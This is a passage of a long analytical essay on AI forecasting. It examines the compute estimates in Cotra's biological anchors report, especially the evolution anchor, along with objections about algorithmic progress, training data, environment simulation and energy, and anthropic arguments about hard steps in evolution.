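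Gundlach and colleagues have since run something close to the language half of the challenge. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated the curves and estimated a gap of about 77 times at the computation levels of 2017. Two earlier studies had estimated the gain from the same transition, one at 60 times and the other at 20 to 50 times.

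Cotra's rate fails Yudkowsky's test. He said it implied a factor of two, but the nearest measurement is a factor of 77. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, so the gap at its scale is probably larger still. However, the figure of 77 rests on a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.

Estimates that run forwards in time also suggest that training efficiency has improved faster than Cotra assumed. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calculates that OpenAI could train a model at the level of GPT-3 with about 1/170 of the computation used for the original. Cotra's halving time would reduce the computation by a factor of eight at most, even by 2026.

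In these experiments, the LSTM kept improving with more computation but fell further behind the Transformer as both grew. This fits Mark Xu's explanation, in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, that every algorithm has a range in which extra computation improves it, beyond which it gains little. In his account, old and new algorithms perform similarly with small amounts of computation, and the new ones mainly extend the range.

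Kosoy concluded from Xu's account that if biology's algorithm is no better than those people can discover, matching biology's computation should be enough to match its performance, which would justify the anchors as upper bounds. But she also concluded that the algorithms of 2020 might soon reach the end of their range. Their replacements could need quite different amounts of computation, so she saw no reason to trust anchors based on scaling up the neural networks of 2020.

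How much this weakens a bound depends on the source of its compute estimate. Suppose that in 2017 a forecaster had measured how LSTMs improve with more computation and calculated how much they would need to reach the level of GPT-2. The estimate would have been at least 77 times too high, so GPT-2 would have arrived earlier than forecast and the estimate would have held as an upper bound.

Cotra's compute estimates come from brains, genomes and evolution, not from measurements of how the methods of 2020 approach a transformative task. If those methods are as far behind the eventual ones as LSTMs are behind Transformers, then at that scale they could need hundreds of times more computation than she estimates, or more. Her bound would then depend on better methods arriving in time.

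Better methods have arrived in time so far. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growing computation may explain much of what looks like algorithmic progress over time, because the most important innovations help more at larger scales. They estimate that by 2023 the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was equivalent to having 352 times as much computation, although the Transformer dates from 2017. This supports Karnofsky's expectation that people who have a lot of computation find ways to use it. It is weaker evidence that they will find whatever is missing when it has nothing to do with scale.

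### Data and training environments

A commenter called greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, argued under Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky's essay that computation might not be the main obstacle to transformative AI. Karnofsky called this "one of the most compelling objections" to the biological anchors method and thought it stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on.

Greghb thought GPT-3 was a lucky case, because its training objective was to predict the next word and people had already written an enormous amount of text to train on. Developers therefore had an obvious use for more compute. If that approach ran out, they would need other data or other environments, meaning settings in which a model can act and receive feedback. He doubted that anyone knew which environments would produce general intelligence. The only upper limit he could suggest on what would be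 needed was the complete history of Earth since life began.

Cotra's definition largely assumes this problem away, because the team it imagines can buy unlimited data. Kokotajlo defended the assumption by arguing that a company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run can spend a tenth as much on people. That would pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and collect data. He added that most of the people he trusted on the subject thought computation was the main bottleneck. Humans also become intelligent from a modest amount of experience, so a machine might not need much data either.

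Greghb answered that money buys data for tasks people already know how to set up, such as translation, and that those tasks became familiar because they were easy. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has already optimised, whereas Cotra's model starts with an untrained network.

He also doubted that better prediction would reliably lead to broader abilities. Two studies that had found such a link used 8 and 24 data points. He gave the example of a physics textbook with the answers at the back. A model that learned physics would predict those answers better, so training puts some pressure on it to learn physics. But nobody knew whether the available text created enough pressure, or how to tell if the model had learned physics.

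Kokotajlo also replied that only one transformative task needs suitable data. Greghb suspected that most such tasks are versions of the same problem. Answering questions, for example, includes translation, since someone can ask how to say a sentence in French. Karnofsky sided with greghb because he would expect transformations to have been more common in history if there were five or more independent ways to transform the world.

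Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of the details but kept his forecast, because he still expected companies with plentiful computation to overcome the remaining obstacles. They could record how researchers and contractors work, or design products that collect useful data. Science and engineering seemed especially suitable, since people already do much of that work on computers. He also thought that much of what makes the human environment demanding is other people. Developers might reproduce that by making AI systems compete with one another, though this would take a lot of computation.

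Developers have since spent money as Karnofsky expected. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. That is the sum in Kokotajlo's example, though Anthropic may not have spent it. Barnett and Besiroglu, who wrote the Direct Approach, left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that builds such environments. The spending also supports greghb's argument, because companies would not pay that much if text and computation were enough. Software has an advantage over much scientific research because a computer can run the tests and score an attempt within minutes.

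Kokotajlo told greghb that anyone with more doubt about data could enter it in Cotra's spreadsheet, for example by raising the share for data from about 5% to 25%. If that increase is taken proportionally from all the anchors, the probability that the evolution anchor's amount of computation would be enough falls from 90% to 70%. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2100 then falls from almost 80% to about 62%. This is slightly below Karnofsky's own estimate of two in three and far above the one in three that he treats as the lowest defensible figure.

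## How the evolution anchor is calculated and what it leaves out

The only upper limit greghb could suggest on the experience an AI might need was the whole history of life on Earth. Cotra's evolution anchor estimates one part of that history, the computation done by animals' nervous systems. She spent less time on it than on any other anchor, although Karnofsky cites it in support of his forecast for 2100.

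### Three inputs

The calculation is a single multiplication:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The calculation counts time from the first neurons. Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first ones to when animals split from other complex life. Timetree.org, a database of when branches of the tree of life separated, puts this about 600 million years ago, but a few lines later she writes of roughly a billion years. Both figures are longer than 10^16 seconds, which is about 320 million years. Six hundred million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds and a billion is 3.2 × 10^16, so an exact calculation would give 2 × 10^41 or 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The slip makes no practical difference, because the other inputs are far less certain.

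Cotra takes the number of animals from a blog post that estimates how many creatures of each kind are alive at any time. She concentrates on nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10^20 and 10^22, and uses 10^21. She bases the computation per animal on *C. elegans*, a nematode with about 7,500 synapses. At one FLOP per synapse per second, the rule of thumb that gives 10^15 FLOP per second for the human brain, a worm performs roughly 10^4 FLOP per second.

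Nematodes add more to the evolution anchor's total computation than people do. One human brain does as much computation as 10^11 nematodes, but there are about 1.4 × 10^11 nematodes for every person alive. All nematodes together perform 10^25 FLOP per second, and all seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24. The totals have been this close only recently, because there were no people for almost all of evolutionary history and then very few, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. A million people would perform a ten-thousandth as much computation as the nematodes.

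Cotra describes the worm as a stand-in for the "average ancestor" of humans. Any species that was an ancestor made up a small share of the animals alive at the time, so counting every worm errs on the high side, which suits an upper bound. But the count may be too low in other ways, because it leaves out other small animals and the precursors of true neurons. Cotra also suggests that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

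She had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly and expected more research could easily improve them. Elsewhere in the document she puts the combined speed of our ancestors at 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second instead of 10^25. Her distribution for the anchor spans many orders of magnitude, so this inconsistency is also harmless.

### Why 10^41 FLOP might be enough

The evolution anchor estimates the computation needed to repeat natural selection from a very primitive start, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. Ahuja and Schmidt argue that it is an upper bound if human designers can search for intelligence at least as well as natural selection did, since they would then need 10^41 FLOP or less. Cotra makes the weaker claim that people's methods should be "about as efficient as natural selection", which implies a requirement near 10^41 FLOP that could be more.

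Her distribution follows the weaker wording. The evolution anchor's median is 10^41 FLOP, so half of its probability lies above that figure. Because the anchor has a weight of 10%, at least five of the 90 percentage points she gives to the evolution anchor "or something cheaper" are for requirements above 10^41 FLOP. So in her model, the chance that 10^41 FLOP would be enough is at most about 85%.

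Cotra saw two ways for people to use less computation than evolution did. They could simulate smaller populations, because food and space determine how many animals a species has, and she suspected that this number was far larger than necessary. They could also test for the wanted behaviour much more cleanly in an artificial environment, since luck has a lot to do with which animals survive and breed in nature.

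She did not lower the median to reflect these savings, partly for simplicity. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which makes little sense for a hypothesis about methods less efficient than modern training. She expected some machine learning researchers to think that people would need much more computation than evolution used. She also wanted the unclaimed savings to make up for whatever she had failed to count, which she called an "easy fudge". The figure of 10^41 therefore partly reflects her judgement that the savings and the omissions roughly cancel, though she didn't estimate either.

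The best evidence that engineers can use far less computation than evolution did is what AI systems can already do. Training AlphaStar used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of animal history. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, which is equivalent to about two seconds of animal history. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, neither system should be able to do more than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

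This comparison is too generous to the engineers, because GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whom evolution had already produced. It also shows that a developer can use the products of evolution without repeating it. Ahuja and Schmidt conclude instead that computation may be a poor measure of what evolution achieved. Their doubt is a stronger objection to using the anchor as a forecast than to using it as an upper bound.

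### Evolution's cost and the cost of a rerun

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the anchor have mixed up the computation that evolution used to produce human intelligence with the computation that people would need to repeat the process on modern computers.

The compute needed to rerun evolution would be an upper bound in its own right, but the 10^41 FLOP estimate covers only the computation done by neurons. Evolution had a planet to work with, while a developer rerunning it would have to simulate one. Treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound therefore requires a further claim, either that a rerun would take no more compute than the neurons used or that people can find a method that doesn't require simulating a planet.

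The cost of a rerun has three parts:

rerun = (neurons + environment) ÷ savings

The neurons are Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. The environment is the computation needed to simulate everything the neurons respond to. The savings are the factor by which designers improve on natural selection, through smaller populations, for example. If the environment costs nine times as much as the neurons, the savings must be at least tenfold for the rerun to stay within 10^41 FLOP. (If evolution was lucky on Earth, people might also have to repeat the rerun many times.)

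### The world around the neurons

Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts that a literal rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people. He found the anchor unusually persuasive for this reason, which is why he objected that Cotra had counted only the neurons. How a neuron behaves depends on what the animal senses, so simulating the neuron also requires simulating the environment the animal senses. AlphaGo's developers similarly had to simulate the Go board as well as the player.

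Sempere didn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His least demanding example was the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. His most demanding was a planet as large as the Earth with a complex atmosphere, and he mentioned a weather-forecasting supercomputer that performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Ahuja and Schmidt converted such figures into totals by supposing that the hardware runs for the whole 10^16 seconds:

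- Minecraft: 5 × 10^11 × 10^16 = 5 × 10^27 FLOP.
- A model of the Earth's atmosphere, on a computer with a peak speed of 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second: 4 × 10^13 × 10^16 = 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

The second total is too high for that model, as they acknowledge. The computer simulates a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10^16 FLOP, so simulating the whole period would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly the same as the Minecraft estimate. Even the faster computer that Sempere mentions, running throughout, would add only 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of 10^41.

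These sums don't settle how much compute an environment needs, because one such world may not be enough for every animal in it. Minecraft's figure is for hardware that serves one player, and a model of the atmosphere contains no soil, predators or prey. The compute needed probably depends on how many animals are looking at the environment and how closely.

A commenter on Sempere's Effective Altruism Forum post, *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, worked out how much computation an environment could use without changing the result. The neurons account for 10^25 FLOP per second, and adding another 4 × 10^24 would still round to 10^25. Spread over the Earth's surface, the addition is about 10^10 FLOP per second for each square metre. Each ten-metre square would then have the equivalent of a powerful graphics card to handle its physics, which the commenter thought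 was probably enough.

Divided among 10^21 worms, the same budget gives each worm about 4,000 FLOP per second. Giving each one a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP per second would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to about 10^48 FLOP. The commenter thought this was too much for worms and preferred to give a card to each human-sized creature. The original budget would give ten billion of those creatures about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

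The objection about simulating environments is strongest for the animals that contribute most to Cotra's total, such as worms. Simulating a person's surroundings could take a thousand graphics cards and still use less compute than simulating the person's brain. But a worm's nervous system performs only 10^4 FLOP per second, so unless the soil, moisture and bacteria around it can be simulated with less than that, the environment takes more compute than the neurons. Leaving the worms out would solve the problem, but it would also remove most of the 10^41 FLOP, and the simulation would no longer follow what evolution did.

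In a passage the commenters quote, Cotra writes that all her anchors assume most of the computation goes into running the model rather than simulating its environment. This is clearly true of models that learn from text or images. She was less sure about models that learn by acting in a simulated world, but still thought it likely, because programs that play video games used about as much computation as the games themselves. If that ratio held for a rerun of evolution, the environment would only double the total.

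Sempere did not find this reassuring enough for a figure that people were using as an upper bound. Another commenter thought Cotra's assumption was reasonable for the other anchors but much harder to justify for evolution, whose environment would take more computation to simulate than an Atari game. Someone replied that training on that scale might consist of an AI playing fairly simple games for a very long time. This is possible, but it gives up the anchor's advantage, because we know that evolution on Earth produced intelligence and don't know that simple games would.

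Other commenters thought the division between neurons and environment was misleading. Simple organisms solve hard problems without neurons, through processes spread across many cells, such as those of an immune system. Cotra's method counts all of that as environment, where a programmer thinking of game physics is likely to forget it. One commenter concluded that anyone who wants a generous upper bound should keep the complications that evolution had rather than assume they did not matter.

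The environment also affects how quickly the compute needed to rerun evolution falls. Cotra's rates of algorithmic progress come from studies of machine learning, and a commenter doubted that the compute needed to simulate environments would fall at the same pace.

### Every atom

The blogger meanderingmoose went much further than Sempere in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. He starts by asking what changes as the system improves. A child's brain changes as the child learns, so it makes sense to count the brain's computation and ignore the heart's. But when a species evolves, its DNA changes, and natural selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings. A neuron's activity then counts only to the extent that it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and the same is true of activity in the heart or gut.

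He concluded that a true upper bound would need a simulation at the level of molecules, and made a rough estimate:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds × 1 FLOP per atom per second = 10^60 FLOP

His post gives the result as 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt treat as a typo because the factors multiply to 10^60. They also think that one FLOP per atom per second is far too low, since every atom affects the atoms around it and the computation needed grows faster than the number of atoms. The factor of a million for everything other than people has no particular basis. Some errors make the estimate too high, because most of the atoms in most bodies probably had nothing to do with the evolution of intelligence.

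The argument about DNA is a good reason to doubt that neurons are a complete measure of evolution's work, but a weaker reason to simulate atoms. Selection acts on what the DNA does for the animal, and a programmer could represent much of that without following each molecule. For example, a simulated creature's genome could be a list of numbers, with a simple rule for turning the list into a body.

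### The Earth's energy

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, estimated the computation evolution required without counting neurons or atoms. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he treated the whole planet as a computer and estimated how much computation its energy supply could support.

It relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. The minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The calculation goes as follows:

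1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit takes about 3 × 10^-23 joules, so that energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year.
3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which reduces the number a hundredfold.
4. Each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures, and real physical systems are 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the minimum.
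5. Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution, which removes another factor of 100 to 1,000.

Erdil arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The ends of his ranges give totals from 10^43 to 10^46.

Ahuja and Schmidt regard this as a more reliable upper bound on evolution's computation than Cotra's, because scientists know the Earth's energy budget well. It should include everything that neurons did and much more, but exactly what else is unclear because nobody has a rule for whether a rotting leaf or a gene dying out counts as information processing.

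They then tried to tighten the estimate by replacing Landauer's minimum with human energy efficiency. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight reaching the Earth must have produced fewer FLOP than a joule used by a person, because most sunlight never did anything resembling computation. Calculating human efficiency from all the food a person eats gave an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, and calculating it from the brain's energy use alone gave 6 × 10^40. Their best guesses for the true amounts were much lower, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37. They suggested that readers who trusted the method might lower the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 2 × 10^40.

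Their upper bounds are hard to reproduce. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet behind them, gives the formula as the energy in the system divided by the energy used per FLOP. A brain uses about 20 watts to perform 10^15 FLOP per second, or 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. A billion years of the Earth's energy budget is 4 × 10^33 joules. Dividing this by the energy per FLOP gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their figure.

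Ahuja and Schmidt either counted only a tiny share of the energy or made a mistake, and their draft does not explain the difference. A small share would be reasonable, because nervous systems use very little of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But the result would then depend on a guess about the share rather than on the well-measured total. Erdil guessed that a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy mattered. At the brain's efficiency, that gives between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, close to his own answer. Ahuja and Schmidt warned that they might not have checked all of their draft, so it gives little reason to move the bound below 10^41.

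These energy estimates don't answer Sempere's objection, whichever of them is right. They set an upper limit on how much information processing can have happened on the Earth, but Sempere is concerned with how much computation it would take to simulate the Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt recognise that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself did. For example, a programmer who wants a faithful copy of a breaking wave has to calculate where each drop will land, although no one does that calculation when a real wave breaks.

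At the brain's efficiency, the atom-by-atom simulation of 10^60 FLOP would use 2 × 10^46 joules, about five trillion times the energy that sunlight supplied to the Earth over a billion years of evolution.

### The designs that evolution tried

A rerun of evolution would also need computation for the environment and the search through brain designs, the two things Jennifer Lin found missing from the anchor. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she also adds simulated bodies, with senses and limbs to connect each brain to its surroundings. Given the state of virtual reality, she didn't expect the environment to be a technical obstacle, but she thought it could take up a significant fraction of the total computation. If it took half, the bound would only double.

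Her point about designs is harder to quantify. Brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, with signals running backwards as well as forwards, and they change their own structure during an animal's life. Lin wrote that researchers don't know how to specify the range of designs that evolution searched. She suggested measuring that range and then calculating how much computation various search methods would need, with a brute-force check of every design as the upper limit.

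Cotra's total already includes part of this compute. Each animal's life tested a brain design, and the 10^41 FLOP cover the nervous systems of all those animals, including the ones whose designs failed. A rerun that searched the same range of designs in the same way would therefore need no extra compute for the search. Lin's point adds to the total if people have to search a different range or use a method that wastes more attempts.

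A bound based on checking every possible genome would be useless. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits.

### Which corrections break the bound

The formula for rerunning evolution converts most of these estimates into a common measure, which is how much designers would need to reduce the computation to stay within 10^41 FLOP.

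| What the estimate covers | Total FLOP | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons only (Cotra) | 10^41 | None |
| Neurons and one world as detailed as Minecraft or the atmospheric model | 10^41, with 4 × 10^29 or less added | None |
| Neurons and a graphics card for every 100 square metres | 1.4 × 10^41 | A factor of 1.4 |
| Neurons and a graphics card for every worm | 10^48 | 10^7 |
| All information processing on Earth (Erdil) | 10^45 | 10^4 |
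| The same, at human efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 | None |
| Every atom | 10^60 | 10^19 |
| A search through brain designs (Lin) | No figure | Unknown |

The commenter who proposed the graphics cards would not have been surprised if better design of the simulation saved six orders of magnitude. Savings that large would bring Erdil's total down to 10^39 FLOP, well inside the bound, and the version with a card for every worm down to 10^42, ten times the bound. They would make no useful difference to the simulation of every atom. But nobody has measured the savings, and Cotra had already used them to offset the missing DNA and the precursors of neurons, so a reader can't also use all of them to offset the computation for the environment.

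Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's essay, suggested how worrying it would be to leave out the computation needed to simulate the environment. If the environment added 10% to the estimate, the error would be within the model's precision. If it needed as much computation as the neurons, that would be concerning. Ten times as much would mean the estimate was a mistake, and 10^10 times as much would be a disaster. By these thresholds, an environment that used one graphics card for each patch of ground would matter little, but one that used a card for every worm would put the error far beyond the point where he would call the estimate a mistake.

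A bound of 10^60 FLOP would be safer than 10^41, since the true requirement is even less likely to exceed it, but it would be useless for forecasting. On Cotra's projections, no project could pay for 10^60 FLOP in any year. The probability of affordability in the inequality behind Karnofsky's argument would therefore be zero, and so would the resulting lower bound on the probability of transformative AI. Meanderingmoose saw little reason to think AI developers would ever run into his limit, since they have human brains to learn from.

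A useful bound has to lie between counting only neurons and counting every atom. Sempere suggested finding the least detailed world in which natural selection could still produce intelligence, then estimating the compute needed to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on the first step and gave up. They could shrink the planet, but a smaller planet has fewer habitats and animals, and so fewer mutations. Simulating only one region would also be imperfect, because its weather depends on conditions outside it. They could skip the long periods when little changed, but they would need to know which periods those were.

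They also concluded that success would defeat the purpose, because the estimate would then rest on speculation about how little computation evolution could have used, rather than on how much it did use. Each detail that a designer removes reduces the computation needed for the rerun, but also makes it less certain that the simulated world would produce intelligence.

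## Whether evolution's success was luck

Even a perfect simulation of the Earth, started from the first neurons, might not produce intelligence again. The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is the computation done in one history that did produce intelligence, and nobody would be here to calculate the figure if it hadn't.

Suppose that a million planets have animals with simple nervous systems and that intelligence evolves on only one. Its inhabitants see a history in which 10^41 FLOP was enough. But a developer who reran evolution from the same starting point would have a one in a million chance of success each time, and would need a million runs on average, or 10^47 FLOP. The inhabitants would exist whether intelligence usually evolves on such planets or almost never does, so they can't tell from their existence alone which figure is right. This is a selection effect, because only planets where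 intelligence evolved have anyone to observe their history.

### Two rules for reasoning from existence

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), eight years before Cotra's report. They were responding to an older argument, made by Moravec among others, that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. They compared two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve smoothly and most planets with life end up with human-level minds. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one planet in 10^1000 produces such minds.

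Whether our existence favours either hypothesis depends on the rule people use to reason about it:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the set of observers you count yourself among.
- The self-indication assumption (SIA): given that you exist, favour hypotheses under which many observers exist, other things being equal.

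In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA alone, you start out thinking heads and tails equally likely. After seeing your room number, you should be about 99% confident of heads, because everyone gets a number that low after heads and only 1% do after tails. If you add SIA, you start out thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people, and seeing your room number brings you back to even odds.

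All evolved observers find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however hard it was, so under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) its success on Earth is no evidence of how hard it was. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because that hypothesis predicts that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't Hard in their sense, even if all the other evidence favoured Hard by a trillion trillion to one.

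SIA seems to support the evolution anchor, though less precisely than the bet suggests. We live on an old planet and see no aliens, and fewer observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom therefore accept that, even under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. That could include a factor of a million. SIA also has implications that many people reject. For example, anyone who gives the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

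### What other animals can show

People who prefer SSA can still use evidence from other animals. Observers are bound to find that every innovation their intelligence required evolved at least once among their own ancestors, but it need not have evolved in any other lineage. Finding that it did, an example of convergent evolution, is evidence that it wasn't extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants may be about as intelligent as the non-human great apes. These cases cover much of the period that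 the evolution anchor measures.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman offers three possible explanations for them. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be hard. Or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and we see its descendants only because of the selection effect.

The third explanation is hard to rule out because nervous systems like ours evolved only once, so octopuses and crows share whatever luck was involved. The second remains possible because no other animal has reached human-level intelligence. This isn't strong evidence of difficulty, though, because humans have left little room for rivals by causing mass extinctions and occupying the niche of dominant tool-user. Shulman and Bostrom add that an octopus's brain may not scale up to human ability, just as nobody can easily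 turn a chess program into a general thinker.

### The timing of hard steps

The timing of evolution is another source of evidence. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, noted the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's main lifetime, although biology and the Sun's physics seemed unrelated. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that we are a rare case in which it happened in time.

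He explained the delay with one or two hard steps, essential events whose average waiting time is long compared with the time available. The chance that a particular hard step happens is tiny and nearly the same in every million years. If it happens within the habitable period T at all, it is therefore about equally likely to happen at any point in it. When n hard steps must happen in order, the chance that all are complete by time t grows as t^n. Where they all succeed, they divide T into n + 1 stretches with the same average length, including the stretch left over at the end:

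average gap ≈ T / (n + 1)

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take from 0.01 to 100 hours to pick on average. In the rare cases where the person succeeds, the three hardest locks take about the same time, 0.2 or 0.3 hours each. A lock that takes a million years on average would also take about that long in the successful cases. Timing can therefore reveal roughly how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

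Later estimates give the Earth about 1.1 billion more habitable years, far fewer than Carter assumed, which allows more hard steps. With seven hard steps, about 22% of planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as the Earth did, since (4.5/5.6)^7 is about 0.22. With a hundred, about three in ten billion would. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life*, gives four as the best guess and puts the number below ten.

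This helps the case for AI. In a LessWrong discussion, *How hard is artificial intelligence*, one of the 2012 paper's authors explained that someone might have expected human intelligence to need hundreds of hard innovations in brain design. The timing rules out nearly all of those scenarios, so engineers have fewer innovations to reproduce. A sceptic there objected that the model ignores mass extinctions, which could undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom concede that such losses would make the model undercount hard steps, but think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

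### Erdil's correction for luck

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil, who also made the thermodynamic estimate of evolution's computation, found that luck adds at most six orders of magnitude to the anchor, which would put it between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. They also report his finding that luck adds nothing if the abilities that matter arose only in the last ten million years. He explains his reasoning in the LessWrong post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*.

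Erdil first worried that the compute bound should be divided by evolution's chance of success, which could be arbitrarily small in an infinite universe. The AI researcher John Schulman (not the Carl Shulman of the 2012 paper) replied that many separate runs are much less useful than one long run. Suppose intelligence needs two equally hard steps and evolves on one planet in a million, so each step has a one in a thousand chance in the time available. A developer who always restarts from scratch needs about a million runs. A single run a thousand times as long has a good chance of passing both steps, because the first step doesn't have to be repeated once it has been passed.

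To apply this, Erdil needed a figure for luck. Hanson had estimated that civilisations which expand visibly through space start about a billion light years apart. Erdil reckoned that a volume of that size contains about 10^20 planets, so the chance per planet is at least about 10^-20. (Civilisations that stay at home would make intelligence more common.) If N equally hard steps share that luck, the correction is about 20/N orders of magnitude:

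| Hard steps | Orders of magnitude added | Evolution anchor in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 5 × 10^42 |

Erdil used ten steps in the discussion and called the resulting factor of 100 relatively insignificant. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimated about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. The limit of six orders of magnitude is close to the result for three steps, the low end of that range.

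The formula assumes that the steps are equally hard, and Hanson's lock example shows that nobody could tell this from their timing. Suppose instead that five steps each had a one in ten chance and the sixth had one in 10^15. The total is still one in 10^20, but a single run would have to be 10^15 times as long, instead of about 2,000 times. If the sixth step was the origin of life, its difficulty doesn't affect the anchor, because a developer starts with working neurons. If it was the step from apes to humans, the anchor rises to 10^56 FLOP. Erdil recognised that the important question was where the luck occurred.

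He adds nothing because he thinks the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. Hard steps should take hundreds of millions of years on average, and this change took less than ten million. But the model always allows one hard step in a short period and limits only additional ones. Shulman and Bostrom infer only that at most one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. Carter himself listed a final breakthrough in brain development among his hard steps.

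Erdil's argument works if only apes could have taken the step to human-level intelligence. Then, with six hard steps, the chance of completing a given one within ten million years is only about 1%, which is good evidence that this step wasn't hard. But if many kinds of clever animal could have taken it, the step had been possible since long before apes existed, and the short time it took after apes appeared doesn't show that it was easy. Erdil said he remained unsure of the argument, and a reader who relies on it has to accept the assumption that only apes could take the step.

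### A history without hard steps

Geobiologists and astronomers have since challenged the model behind both of his results. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They grant that the spacing of these events fits the model, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years and the longest gaps only two or three times the shortest. But they dispute the inference that an event that happened only once must have been improbable.

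Innovations that seem to have evolved only once may not have been improbable, because evidence of repeated origins may have vanished. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to an ancient merger between a cell and a bacterium. This merger was long thought unique, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known species, and if it had lived and died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed it. The first organisms to make an innovation may also have prevented others from repeating it, either by taking the available niches or by changing the planet. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the conditions in which life began.

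Mills and colleagues propose that humans came late because the Earth took billions of years to become habitable for them and for some of their predecessors. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it. *Science Advances* published the final version of their paper in February 2025.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply on his blog, Hanson accepts that any one of the steps might have waited for the right environment. But he thinks that without hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between them to match each other and also the time the Earth has left. He also asks why the universe looks empty if civilisations like ours are common on old Earth-like planets. He says some enormous obstacle would have to lie ahead of us, which the paper he is replying to doesn't explore. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system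 transitions*, Watson includes slow environmental change among the alternatives but still finds the model attractive, partly because it gives the simplest explanation for the absence of aliens.

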